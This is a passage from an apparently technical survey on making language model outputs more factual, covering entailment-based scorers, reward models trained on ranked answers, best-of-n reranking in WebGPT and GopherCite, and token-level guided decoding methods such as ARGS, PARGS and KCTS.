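Accuracy on standard entailment benchmarks did not predict these results well. Decomposable attention, which came last, had scored 86.4% on one such benchmark. To see where the models went wrong, Falke and colleagues built 373 test cases, each with one source sentence, a correct summary sentence and an incorrect one about the same content. ESIM ranked the incorrect sentence higher in 32.4% of cases and BERT in 35.9%, compared with 16.1% for crowdworkers.

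In one case, the house built for former Australian prime minister Malcolm Fraser had opened for inspection a day after his death, but the summary incorrectly said that the house "was built for inspection". All five models gave the incorrect sentence an entailment probability of at least 96%, and only BERT rated the correct alternative higher, at 99%. Falke and colleagues suggest that this happened because the models had learned from text unlike news articles and because entailment models tend to treat shared words as a sign of entailment. This tendency is especially unhelpful for summaries, where incorrect sentences often consist almost entirely of words from the article.

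### What later entailment models changed

Better training data soon improved results on this ranking task. In *Adversarial NLI for Factual Correctness in Text Summarisation Models*, Barrantes (2020) repeated the task with transformers fine-tuned on Adversarial NLI, a dataset of examples that people wrote to fool existing entailment models. These transformers were significantly more accurate than the earlier models.

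More recently, Ri, Deas and McKeown (2025) compared scorers in *Reranking-based Generation for Unbiased Perspective Summarization*, where the task is to summarise one political side's position from several opinion articles. They built 370 pairs of articles and summaries with known faithfulness by mixing real key points with false ones, which they made by reversing real points or taking points from the opposing side. They then measured how well each scorer's ratings correlated with true faithfulness, and how often it put two summaries of the same article in the right order (50% by chance).

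| Scorer | Rank correlation | Pairs in the right order |
|---|---|---|
| SummaC (entailment) | −0.02 | 31.5% |
| ROUGE-L precision (word overlap) | 0.33 | 71.4% |
| MiniCheck (fact-checking by entailment) | 0.58 | 74.7% |
| AlignScore (factual consistency) | 0.65 | 77.3% |
| Mistral-7B, prompted to rate faithfulness | 0.71 | 53.7% |

The newer specialised models, MiniCheck and AlignScore, are much better than SummaC, so the choice of entailment scorer matters a great deal. Their lead over simple word overlap is clear in the correlations but small in pair ordering, where the margins of error are six to eight percentage points. A reranker depends on pair ordering because it only compares candidates for the same input. Mistral-7B, a general language model used as a judge, has the highest correlation but orders pairs barely better than chance. Many pairs may be ties if it rates summaries on a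 coarse scale, such as the whole numbers from 1 to 5 used in the prompt for a related measure.

These constructed errors also differ from the ones in Falke's summaries. A key point that reverses the article's position may be easier to detect than a sentence that attributes an action from the article to the wrong person.

Ri and colleagues then tested reranking. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote nine summaries for each input, and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct rated them for faithfulness and coverage of the key points. Reranking outperformed the baseline, a plain request to the same Llama model for a summary, in both human and automatic evaluations. It also outperformed two prompting methods that improved only marginally on the baseline. In one, several copies of a model debate, and in the other, a model criticises and revises its own text. Fine-tuning the Llama model on the reranked summaries with direct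 preference optimisation, which trains directly on comparisons, improved faithfulness further. The automatic coverage measure used a different model from the Qwen scorer, so the system was not simply choosing summaries with the same measure used to evaluate them.

### Training a reward model on ranked answers

An entailment model needs a source text and rates only whether that text supports the answer. A reward model can learn any standard that people or automatic checks can express by comparing answers, so it is also useful for open questions.

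The usual recipe for training a reward model comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors, who ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt from best to worst. A ranking of $K$ answers contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so four answers yield 6 comparisons and nine yield 36. The reward model starts as a language model. Developers replace its last layer, which scores the vocabulary, with one that outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$.

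Training uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a person will prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma\big(r(x,a) - r(x,b)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}.$$

If the scores are 1.2 and 0.4, the difference is 0.8 and the predicted probability that the person prefers the first answer is 0.69. The loss for a pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave the observed choice. It is 0.37 if the person preferred the first answer and 1.17 if they preferred the second. Training reduces the loss by raising the score of the preferred answer relative to the other one, and the adjustment is larger when the model ranked the pair in the wrong order.

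For a full ranking, the loss is the average over all of its pairs, where $y_w$ is the preferred answer in a pair and $y_l$ the other:

$$L = -\frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{(w,l)} \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big).$$

If a third answer scores −0.3 and the person ranked the three in the same order as the scores, the pair losses are 0.37, 0.40 and 0.20, which average 0.33. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that averaging prevents prompts with many answers from dominating. Without it, a prompt with nine answers would contribute six times as many terms as a prompt with four.

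The pairs from one ranking also need to stay together during training. When OpenAI's researchers shuffled all pairs into one dataset, each answer appeared in up to $K-1$ updates, and the reward model overfitted after a single pass through the data. Processing the whole ranking at once prevented the overfitting and saved computation, because the model has to score each of nine answers only once to compare all 36 pairs.

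A reward model's scores can't be much more reliable than the human judgments it was trained on. OpenAI's trained labellers agreed with one another on 72.6% of comparisons. Reward models trained on labellers' comparisons predicted those labellers' choices with 72.4% accuracy and other labellers' choices with 69.6% accuracy.

Another limitation is that the loss depends only on differences between the scores of answers to the same prompt. Adding 5 to the score of every answer to one question would leave the loss unchanged. A score of 1.2 therefore has no fixed meaning and is not the probability that the answer is true.

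Some newer reward models, called generative reward models, read two answers and write a judgement of which is better, often after some explicit reasoning, instead of outputting a number. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a generative and a conventional reward model on the same preference data, both from a three-billion-parameter Llama model. The generative one ranked pairs of answers significantly better on two benchmarks. However, its judgements can be inconsistent. It may rank A above B, B above C and C above A, which is impossible with numerical scores. One solution is to compare every pair and count each answer's wins, but this takes many more model calls than rating each answer once.

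### Who decides which answer is more factual

The reward model learns whatever standard the labellers used to rank the answers, whether or not that standard was truthfulness. OpenAI told its InstructGPT labellers to put helpfulness to the user first when they ranked answers for training, and to prioritise truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. A reward model trained on such rankings may well prefer a detailed wrong answer to an admission of ignorance. Developers who want to select for factuality need rankings that put the more factual answer first.

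People can provide these rankings, but checking facts is slow and often requires expertise. The two systems in the next subsection make checking easier by giving raters a source for each claim.

Alternatively, developers can rank the candidates with an automatic claim-checking score such as FActScore or VeriScore, but this would usually be too slow to do while a user waits. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) reports that VeriScore can take several minutes to verify one response. At three minutes each, checking sixteen candidates one after another would take 48 minutes. It is more practical to check a large set of answers in advance and train a reward model on the resulting rankings. How the ranking counts claims then matters, because a reward based on supported claims can rise when an answer includes more true but irrelevant ones, as *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*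 (2026) found for one recent method.

When a document is available, an entailment model is a cheaper source of rankings for training a reward model, but the reward model will also learn the entailment model's mistakes. For instance, ESIM gave the false sentence about Fraser's house a score of 96% and the true one 94%, so it would have ranked the false sentence higher.

Rankings may not be necessary where good worked solutions exist. In *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) trained a scorer to distinguish two groups of reasoning. The first group was expert reasoning and model-written reasoning that reached the same answer. The second was reasoning that reached a different answer or that they had deliberately corrupted. Using the scorer to choose among 16 attempts improved accuracy by up to 17.4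 percentage points on mathematical, scientific and medical questions. Accuracy measured only whether the final answer was right, so the result does not show that the accompanying text contained fewer false statements.

Ranking factual answers well on a benchmark doesn't guarantee better factual answers from best-of-n. *RewardBench 2* (2025) used 113 reward models to select answers in seven tests, covering mathematics, coding, instruction following and other skills. The models' benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with their average results on these tests, and the factuality part of the benchmark was the most predictive. But the correlation was lower for PopQA, a test of short factual questions. PopQA results also correlated less with results on the other tests, which suggests that they depend on something besides a reward model's general skill. For example, selection can't help much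 if the base model rarely produces the right answer.

### WebGPT and GopherCite

Two systems from 2021 and 2022 showed that reranking answers with a reward model trained on human preferences could compete with reinforcement learning, which uses the reward model's scores to update the generator's weights. They remain useful because each compares the two approaches using the same reward model.

*WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) gave OpenAI's GPT-3 a text-based web browser. The model searched with Bing, quoted passages from web pages and wrote an answer with references. It learned this by imitating about 6,000 human demonstrations. People also made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, mostly to questions from ELI5, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. They could see the references and judged accuracy, coherence and overall usefulness. About 16,000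 of these comparisons were used to train a reward model.

With the largest, 175-billion-parameter model, people preferred the best of 64 answers from the imitation-trained version to a single answer from that version 68% of the time. They preferred a single answer from the version trained with reinforcement learning to a single imitation-trained answer only 58% of the time. Combining the two methods offered little benefit over best-of-64 alone.

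Nakano and colleagues suggest several explanations. Best-of-64 uses far more computation per question, and the model can visit many more websites over 64 attempts before the reward model compares the results. The reward model had also learned mainly from answers by imitation-trained and reranked models, so its scores may have been less reliable for answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning also made the answers less varied, so a reranker had less to choose from. Finally, careful tuning of the imitation-trained baseline closed much of the gap first seen between it and the reinforcement learning model.

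Raters also preferred WebGPT's best-of-64 answers to the demonstrators' own answers 56% of the time. On TruthfulQA, 75% of the system's answers were true and 54% were both true and informative, more than for GPT-3 alone but less than for humans. These figures are for the whole system, including the search engine and imitation training, so they don't isolate the effect of reranking. Nakano and colleagues believed that WebGPT hallucinated less than GPT-3 on ELI5, but did not test this directly because labellers found it hard to spot subtle hallucinations. Some answers also relied on poor sources, and one stated that a wish can come true "by the power of thought".

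DeepMind's GopherCite uses a simpler retrieval process and gives clearer measurements of support. In *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned the 280-billion-parameter Gopher model to answer each question with a short claim and a verbatim quote from a document. The system sends the question to Google, gives the generator one retrieved document at a time and collects up to 64 answers. A 7-billion-parameter reward model then picks the best. They trained the reward model on 33,242 pairs of answers from which people had chosen the better one. These raters also judged whether each answer was plausible and whether its quote supported it, and the researchers trained the reward model to predict these judgements too. Like the raters, the reward model gets the quote but not the full document.

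The final evaluation used 115 questions from Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with mostly short answers, and 121 questions from ELI5. The percentages below are the shares of answers that human raters found both plausible and supported.

| System | Natural Questions | ELI5 |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning, first answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, first answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
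| Supervised fine-tuning, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, reranked | 74.8% (best of 64) | 66.9% (best of 16) |

Reranking raised the supervised model's score by almost 30 points on Natural Questions and more than 20 on ELI5. Reinforcement learning without reranking raised it by about 10 points on each. Combining the two worked better than reranking alone on ELI5 but worse on Natural Questions. With so few questions, the 90% confidence intervals extend six to eight points either way, so the differences between the two reranked systems are uncertain. Menick and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning reduced the variety of answers, as Nakano and colleagues also found, and that its training used a higher proportion of ELI5 questions. Natural Questions' own answers and evidence paragraphs scored 83.5%.

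GopherCite also replied "I don't know" when even the best candidate's reward model score fell below a threshold. When it attempted 70% of the questions, more than 90% of its answers to Natural Questions and more than 80% of its answers to ELI5 were plausible and supported. A threshold on the generator's own probability for its answer worked less well. Training on pairs alone does not make scores comparable across questions, so the extra training on individual judgements of support may have helped the reward model threshold work.

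As with SimpleQA, the higher percentage comes with fewer good answers. A model that answers all 100 questions with a success rate of 80% gives 80 good answers and 20 bad ones. If it answers only 70 of them, with a success rate of 90%, it gives 63 good answers and 7 bad ones. The threshold removes 13 bad answers, but also 17 good ones.

An answer can also be supported by its source and still be false. On TruthfulQA, raters found 59.3% of GopherCite's reranked answers plausible and supported, but only 22.4% true. The original Gopher, without retrieval or reranking, gave true answers 31.0% of the time, though fewer of its answers were informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted the company's slogan. When asked what firemen do to houses containing controversial books, it answered that they burn them and cited the novel *Fahrenheit 451*.

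Menick and colleagues point out that requiring a quote made such mistakes more likely. Few people publish a page explaining that Red Bull doesn't cause wings to grow, so a true answer has little to quote. GopherCite also used whatever sources Google returned, while WebGPT's labellers were told to look for trustworthy ones. Both systems selected the answers their raters would probably prefer, and GopherCite's raters were mostly checking the quote.

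### How far best-of-n moves from the base model

Best-of-n leaves the base model's weights alone, but the answers that users see follow a different distribution from single samples. The usual measure of this change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let $\pi(y)$ be the probability that the base model writes answer $y$, and $\pi_n(y)$ the probability that best-of-n returns it. The divergence is

$$D(\pi_n \,\|\, \pi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_n}\left[\ln \frac{\pi_n(y)}{\pi(y)}\right].$$

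The divergence is zero when $n = 1$ and grows as selection shifts probability from some answers to others. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. A small divergence suggests that the system has largely kept the base model's other abilities.

A simple formula limits it. Suppose that every possible answer has a different rating and that no single answer is very likely. Give each answer a position $u$ between 0 and 1, equal to the probability that a fresh sample from the base model would have a lower rating. For a single sample, every position is equally likely. For the highest of $n$ independent samples, the density at $u$ is $n u^{n-1}$, which is concentrated near 1. The divergence is then

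$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \ln\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \ln n - \frac{n-1}{n},$$

because the average of $\ln u$ under this density is $-1/n$. With 16 candidates, the result is 2.77 − 0.94, or 1.84 nats. The number depends only on $n$, whatever the scorer is rating.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. Their example is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad output only if all $n$ samples are bad, which has probability $1/2^n$. As $n$ increases, the true divergence approaches $\ln 2$, or about 0.69 nats, while the formula's value keeps growing. Short factual questions resemble this example when the model has only a few answers to choose from, so the true divergence for them is probably well below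 the bound.

*Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) derives the same bound differently, using the fact that processing a random quantity cannot increase the divergence between two of its distributions. Here the continuous position $u$ determines the answer, and information is lost whenever many positions give the same answer.

Beirami and colleagues also show that, when the scorer decides which answer is better, the best of $n$ answers beats a single sample from the base model at most $n/(n+1)$ of the time. If we draw $n+1$ answers and set one aside, by symmetry that one has a $1/(n+1)$ chance of being rated highest. For 4, 16 and 64 candidates, the limits are 80%, 94% and 98%, so most of the possible gain comes from the first few candidates. The gain can be much smaller when people decide, as in WebGPT, where they preferred the best of 64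 only 68% of the time, since the reward model predicts their choices imperfectly and they don't always agree with one another.

The divergence measures how much selection changes the distribution, but not whether the change is an improvement. If the scorer makes systematic errors, selecting from more candidates can eventually favour answers it overrates over better ones.

### When no candidate is right

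As the Canberra example showed, even a perfect scorer can only choose from what the base model has written. If each sample is right with probability $p$, at least one of $n$ independent samples is right with probability

$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

This probability is the coverage. It sets the highest accuracy that reranking can reach.

| Candidates | $p$ = 10% | $p$ = 2% | $p$ = 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 34% | 8% | 2% |
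| 16 | 81% | 28% | 8% |
| 64 | 99.9% | 73% | 27% |

With 16 samples, a perfect scorer can raise accuracy from 10% to 81%, but it can raise 0.5% accuracy only to 8%. Going from 0.5% to 81% would take about 336 samples. Best-of-n can multiply the probability of any particular answer by at most $n$, because the system can only return an answer that appears in at least one sample. Reranking is therefore most useful when the model sometimes gives the right answer, and least useful for obscure facts that it hardly ever gets right.

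Average accuracy can make reranking look more promising than it is. Suppose a model is right 10% of the time overall because it has a 20% chance on half of the questions and no chance on the rest. Sixteen samples per question then include a right answer for 97% of the first half and none of the second, so coverage is 49%, compared with 81% if every question had a 10% chance. Estimating coverage properly requires several samples for each question.

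When answers are long, every candidate may contain some error. If a biography makes 30 claims, each with an independent 80% chance of being true, only about one biography in 800 would be free of errors, and 16 samples would include such a biography just 2% of the time. A perfect scorer could still choose the candidate with the fewest errors, which would have 27.6 true claims on average instead of 24. In reality, errors tend to occur together, for instance when the model confuses two people with the same name. The number of errors would then vary more between candidates than in this calculation, but a candidate that starts well could still end badly, and a reranker can't combine the best parts of different candidates.

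Reranking accuracy falls short of coverage because scorers make mistakes. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) describes TokenHD, a detector that estimates the probability of an error at each token. The experiment used problems that the base model had got wrong, with ten new solutions generated for each. Taking the most common answer gave an accuracy of 25.8%. Choosing the solution with the lowest average error probability raised this to 31.8%, and a variant that considered only each solution's most reliable token did better still. At least one of the ten solutions was correct for 56.4% of the problems, so selection by average error probability missed a correct solution for about a quarter of them.

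## Scoring unfinished answers token by token

A reranker can reject a bad answer only after the base model has finished it. Token-level guidance could prevent the error, but the scorer has to rate text that is not yet true or false. "The capital of Australia is" makes no claim, and even "The capital of Australia is Sydney" could continue ", according to a common misconception" and be true. Token-level guidance requires a rating at every token, but entailment models and fact-checkers work on complete statements.

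### The value of a prefix

The usual solution is to rate a prefix by the answers it is likely to lead to. Let $x$ be the prefix, $r(y)$ the rating of a finished answer $y$, and $\pi(y \mid x)$ the probability that the base model finishes $x$ as $y$. The value function is the average rating of the finished answers:

$$V(x) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(y).$$

If true answers are rated 1 and false ones 0, the value of a prefix is the probability that the finished answer will be true. This is the factor that appears in Bayes' theorem when it is applied to classifier-guided decoding. Suppose a user asks when a bridge opened and the base model has written "It opened in". The next token may be "19", leading to an exact year, or "the", leading to a decade such as "the 1930s". If the base model gets the year right 30% of the time and the decade 90% of the time, the two prefixes have values of 0.3 and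 0.9, so guidance favours the decade. The answer is then more likely to be true but less precise.

Nobody can compute this sum exactly, because it covers every possible answer. Controlled Decoding (Mudgal and colleagues) trains a scorer to approximate it by minimising squared error. In one version, the base model writes complete answers, a reward model rates them, and the scorer learns to predict each answer's rating from every prefix of it. Because the mean minimises squared error, with enough samples the scorer approaches the average rating of the answers that follow each prefix. In the other version, the target for each prefix is the average of the scorer's own estimates one token later, weighted by the base model's probabilities. Only complete answers use the real rating as their target. This version can learn from answers that another model wrote, but it needs the base model's probabilities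 during training.

A classifier trained with FUDGE's method estimates the same quantity if the base model generated the training texts. If people wrote them, the classifier learns how human text tends to end, and the base model may usually make mistakes when it continues a prefix that a person would finish correctly.

Deng and Raffel (2023), in *Reward-Augmented Decoding*, also train on every prefix, using texts that people have rated for toxicity or sentiment. For a text of $l$ tokens with a true rating $\hat{r}$, where $r_t$ is the scorer's estimate after $t$ tokens, the loss is

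$$L = \frac{\sum_{t=1}^{l} t\,(r_t - \hat{r})^2}{l(l+1)/2}.$$

The factor $t$ gives later prefixes more weight. In a three-token text, the weights are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6, so an error after the first token counts a third as much as the same error after the last.

Reward-Augmented Decoding's main advance was reducing the computation needed to score candidate tokens. Its scorer reads only from left to right, so the system can store its internal results for earlier tokens and reuse them as the text grows. With 20 candidates at each of 100 steps, a scorer that rereads the whole text for each candidate processes about 101,000 tokens, compared with 2,000 for one that reads only the new token. With the smallest GPT-2 as the scorer, Deng and Raffel estimate that guidance multiplies the computation for decoding by 3.4 for GPT-2 Large but by only 1.03 for Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. The method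 controlled toxicity and sentiment better than earlier ways of reweighting tokens and about as well as retraining. Deng and Raffel did not test factual accuracy.

### Reward models for full answers on unfinished text

Training a separate scorer for prefixes takes extra work, and many reward models for complete answers already exist. Khanov, Burapacheep and Li (2024), in *ARGS*, apply such a model directly to unfinished text. At each step, the system appends each of the base model's $k$ most likely tokens to the prefix, has the reward model score the result, and computes

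$$s(v) = \text{LM}(v \mid x) + w\, r(x, v),$$

where $\text{LM}(v \mid x)$ is the base model's score for token $v$ and $w$ is a weight. The system picks the token with the highest total or samples according to the totals. The reward model runs $k$ times per token.

Khanov and colleagues tested ARGS on a seven-billion-parameter LLaMA using human preference data on helpful and harmless replies. With ten candidates per step, the average reward was 19.56% higher than with greedy decoding. The same reward model guided the text and scored it, so this gain mainly confirms that the search worked. As a more independent check, they had GPT-4 compare answers to 300 prompts, and it rated ARGS as good as or better than the baseline in 64.33% of cases. Raising the reward weight too far lowered the average reward and made replies less coherent with the prompt. Khanov and colleagues suspect that a high weight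 favours tokens with immediate reward at the expense of the rest of the answer.

This shortcut has no theoretical guarantee. Rashid, Wu and colleagues (2024) prove in *A Critical Look At Tokenwise Reward-Guided Text Generation* that a reward model trained only on comparisons between complete answers may give prefixes arbitrary scores. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the scores of complete answers, so a model could minimise it while giving every prefix a score of zero. Guidance would then add the same number to every candidate until the last token, and the base model would write almost the entire answer unguided. The scores could also be misleading, since training does not prevent a prefix that can only lead to a bad answer from getting a high score.

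The proof shows what the loss permits, which may not be what trained reward models usually do. A reward model starts as a language model, so its scores for an unfinished answer are probably somewhat related to its scores for the finished one. The improvement from ARGS also suggests this.

Rashid and colleagues' method, PARGS, trains the reward model on prefixes so that their scores are meaningful. They cut both answers of a labelled pair to the same length, assume that the better answer also has the better prefix, and apply the Bradley–Terry loss at many lengths. With enough data, the difference between two prefix scores reflects how often answers that start with one prefix beat answers that start with the other. The following table gives average rewards for complete answers, scored by a separate reward model on 100 samples per task. Rewards are comparable only within a column, and the standard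 errors are mostly between 0.1 and 0.3.

| Method | Reddit summaries | Dialogue | General instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided (top-k sampling) | −0.11 | −1.42 | −0.18 |
| Controlled Decoding | 0.32 | −1.08 | −0.04 |
| ARGS | 1.57 | −0.97 | 0.01 |
| PARGS | 2.36 | −0.88 | 0.21 |
| Best of 10 | 2.20 | 0.17 | 1.15 |
| Direct preference optimisation | 0.81 | −0.79 | −0.57 |

PARGS clearly beat ARGS on summaries, but its lead in dialogue was well within the margin of error. ARGS also outscored Controlled Decoding on summaries, even though Controlled Decoding has the better-founded objective, which was designed for prefixes. Reranking ten complete answers with a reward model did far better than any token-level method on two of the three tasks. It added nine times the base model's computation, compared with 4.3 times for PARGS on summaries and 0.47 times in dialogue, where the reward model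 was about a twentieth of the base model's size.

### The average ending or the best ending

A year later, much the same team criticised its own remedy in *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* (Rashid, Wu and colleagues, 2025). The paper's counterexamples are abstract, but they can be applied to the question about the bridge. Suppose the bridge opened in 1932. The best answer is "It opened in 1932", a vaguer one is "It opened in the 1930s", and two wrong ones are "It opened in 1923" and "It opened in 1941". The training data contain three comparisons: the exact answer beats the vague one, and the vague one beats each wrong one.

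Three of the answers begin "It opened in 19", and in the comparisons this beginning wins once and loses twice against "It opened in the". PARGS therefore assigns "19" a one-in-three chance of being the better continuation and scores it $\ln 2$, or 0.69, lower than "the". This steers the decoder away from the only beginning that leads to the best answer, just because that beginning appears more often in losing answers.

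The value function has a similar bias. In the counterexample to Controlled Decoding, the best answer has a rating of 6, the second-best 4 and a bad one −6. If the base model follows "19" with the right year half the time and a wrong one otherwise, the average is 0, compared with 4 for the vague answer. Rashid and colleagues argue that a prefix should instead get the rating of its best possible ending, which would be 6. They impose this through the condition

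$$V(x) = \max_v V(x, v),$$

meaning that a prefix is worth as much as its best one-token extension. Training alternates between ordinary comparisons of complete answers and a squared-error loss that enforces this condition. The resulting reward model, called FaRMA, also returns scores for the entire vocabulary in a single pass. On the summarisation task, this reduced the average generation time from 19.4 to 2.99 seconds. Rashid (2026), in *Efficient Inference-time Control and Alignment*, a doctoral thesis that includes both papers, concludes that stable guidance requires reward models designed for individual tokens.

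The choice between scoring a prefix by its average ending and by its best ending depends on how well the scorer can guide later tokens. If the scorer can recognise 1932 when the base model reaches the year, choosing the riskier prefix makes sense. If it can't, the system will finish with a wrong year half the time, and the lower average is the more accurate estimate. Almost any harmless prefix has some true ending, so the best-ending rule gives little warning about facts that neither the base model nor the scorer knows.

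The formula for the ideal guided distribution lies between the two. If the goal is to multiply the probability of each complete answer by $\exp(\beta\, r(y))$, where $\beta$ sets the strength of guidance, the correct value of a prefix is

$$V_\beta(x) = \frac{1}{\beta} \ln \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(y)}.$$

This value approaches the average rating when guidance is very weak, and the best rating the base model could reach when guidance is very strong. For the prefix ending in "19", it is 1.70 at $\beta = 0.1$ and 5.31 at $\beta = 1$. The decade is rated 4, so weak guidance should prefer the decade and strong guidance should prefer the exact year. The sum again runs over every possible ending, and the number of endings grows exponentially with length, so every practical method approximates it.

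### Labelling the first hallucinated token

All the methods so far target general preferences, toxicity or sentiment. *KCTS* (Choi, Fang and colleagues, 2023) applies the same idea to contextual hallucination. The system receives a passage of knowledge along with the conversation, and its scorer estimates the probability that the finished reply will be grounded in that passage. The scorer consists of small adapters and one extra layer on the base model, which increase the model's weight count by 0.21% and can be switched off.

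The difficulty is how to label prefixes for training. Suppose that the passage describes a steel bridge and the reply is "The bridge opened in 1932 and consists of wood". The reply as a whole is ungrounded, but everything before "wood" is fine. Choi and colleagues compare three labelling schemes:

- **Random truncation**, which they use for FUDGE, cuts the reply at a random point and gives the piece the label of the whole reply. The scorer may therefore learn that "The bridge opened in 1932" is ungrounded. It also learns from only part of each reply.
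- **One label for every token**, as in an earlier method called NADO, uses the entire reply but marks every token as negative, including the correct year.
- **Reward Inflection Point Approximation**, or RIPA, marks tokens as positive up to the first hallucinated one and negative from there on. Here "wood" is the first negative token, and anything that follows it is negative too.

RIPA also keeps the labels negative after the error because a reply with one ungrounded claim can't become fully grounded again. Choi and colleagues add that an early hallucination often leads a model to make more unsupported claims to stay consistent with it.

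If the base model wrote many replies from the same prefix, the older schemes' labels would still average out to the probability of a grounded ending, which is the value function. But each prefix usually appears only once in the training data, so a harmless beginning keeps whatever label its single ending gave it. RIPA's labels are less noisy, but they mark only whether an error has already occurred, so a prefix from which the base model is about to go wrong still counts as positive. A RIPA scorer is therefore closer to an error detector than to a predictor of how the reply will end.

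People would have to read every reply word by word to provide such labels, so Choi and colleagues generated them automatically. In one method, they paired a reply with a random passage on another topic and marked every token in the reply as negative. In the other, they swapped the passage, cut the reply at a random point and had a language model finish it at a temperature above 1, which encourages hallucination. They then marked only the newly written tokens as negative. They mixed the two methods equally for dialogue and used only the second for summaries. The second method's labels mark where the language model took over, so the first negative token may be a harmless "and" rather than the error itself.

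### Searching ahead

RIPA alone can reweight tokens as FUDGE does, and Choi and colleagues call this combination Knowledge Weighted Decoding, or KWD. Their full method, Knowledge-Constrained Tree Search (KCTS), explores several continuations before committing to a token. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, an algorithm best known from game-playing programs. The current prefix is the root of a tree, each branch adds a token, and one simulation has four steps:

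1. **Selection.** Starting at the root, the algorithm follows the most promising branch until it reaches a prefix that it has not yet extended.
2. **Expansion.** The base model proposes its $k$ most likely next tokens, which become new branches.
3. **Evaluation.** The standard algorithm would now finish the reply and rate it. KCTS saves this work by having the RIPA scorer rate the unfinished text.
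4. **Backpropagation.** The algorithm adds this score to the running average of every prefix on the path back to the root.

After a fixed number of simulations, the system writes the token whose branch it visited most often and starts again from there. Selection balances good results against unexplored options. For each branch $i$, the algorithm computes

$$\bar{V}_i + c\, p_i \frac{\sqrt{N}}{1 + n_i},$$

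where $\bar{V}_i$ is the branch's average score so far, $p_i$ its probability under the base model, $n_i$ the number of visits to it, $N$ the number of visits to its parent, and $c$ a constant that controls exploration. Suppose that $c = 1$ and that nine simulations have passed through the parent. Six went to a token with probability 0.6 and an average groundedness of 0.3, which now gets 0.56. Three went to a token with probability 0.2 and an average of 0.9, which gets 1.05, so the next simulation goes there. A third token with probability 0.2 and no visits gets 0.60 and already ranks above the first.

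The search partly makes up for RIPA's narrow labels. If a prefix tends to lead to errors, deeper simulations will reach those errors, and the resulting low scores will reduce the prefix's average.

### What KCTS achieved

The main test used Wizard of Wikipedia, a set of conversations in which one speaker draws on Wikipedia passages. The base model was Flan-T5-XL, a three-billion-parameter model from Google. UniEval, an automatic evaluator, scored the replies for groundedness and naturalness. The copying score measures how closely the reply matches the passage character by character, with 100 for an exact copy.

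| System | Prefix labels | Tree search | Groundedness | Naturalness | Copying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unguided | – | no | 75.7 | 71.7 | 37.1 |
| NADO | One for every token | no | 81.1 | 74.1 | 50.1 |
| FUDGE | Random truncation | no | 83.5 | 73.7 | 54.0 |
| Tree search baseline | Random truncation | yes | 83.9 | 74.5 | 54.2 |
| KWD | RIPA | no | 87.9 | 70.3 | 56.6 |
| KCTS | RIPA | yes | 91.8 | 62.3 | 51.9 |
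| Supervised fine-tuning | – | no | 95.2 | 76.4 | 37.8 |

Replacing random truncation with RIPA's better labels raised groundedness by 4.3 points without any search, which accounts for about half of KCTS's lead over FUDGE. Tree search added 3.9 points with RIPA but only 0.4 with random truncation, so it helped little without a scorer that could detect errors as the search reached them.

However, naturalness fell by more than nine points compared with the unguided model, mostly when the search was added. Fine-tuning the same base model on the task gave more grounded and more natural replies and hardly increased copying. Choi and colleagues include the fine-tuned model only for reference, because they want to avoid retraining, which can damage a model's other abilities.

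Copying is an easy way to be grounded, since a system that repeats the passage can't contradict it. Choi and colleagues suggest that a copying score of 70 or more would make replies less useful. KCTS scores below 70 but well above the unguided model. It copies slightly less than FUDGE but is more grounded, so copying alone can't explain its advantage.

Human ratings support the ranking but not the drop in naturalness. Three raters judged replies to 100 examples on a scale from 1 to 3. Average groundedness was 1.95 for the unguided model, 2.19 for FUDGE, 2.37 for KCTS and 2.62 for OpenAI's ChatGPT. KCTS also scored higher than FUDGE on relevance and on fluency (2.92 to 2.82). When Choi and colleagues left out replies that raters considered copied, KCTS still led FUDGE by 2.24 to 1.97. But two of the three raters had co-written the paper, and their fluency ratings may not measure the same property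 as UniEval's naturalness score.

Much of the benefit came from guiding the start of the reply. Groundedness was 85.9 when KCTS guided only the first five tokens and the base model wrote the rest, and 90.0 when KCTS guided the first 16. A good start evidently makes the rest of the reply more likely to be grounded, so an operator can save computation by switching off the search after a few words.

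On news summaries, UniEval's score for consistency with the article rose from 86.0 for the unguided model to 96.0 with KCTS and 96.6 with KWD, so by this measure the search gave no improvement beyond that from the better labels. Human raters found few unsupported claims in 50 KCTS summaries, giving them an average groundedness of 2.97, slightly above ChatGPT's 2.93. But they rated ChatGPT's summaries as much more complete, at 2.88 compared with 2.40, because KCTS left out more of the article.

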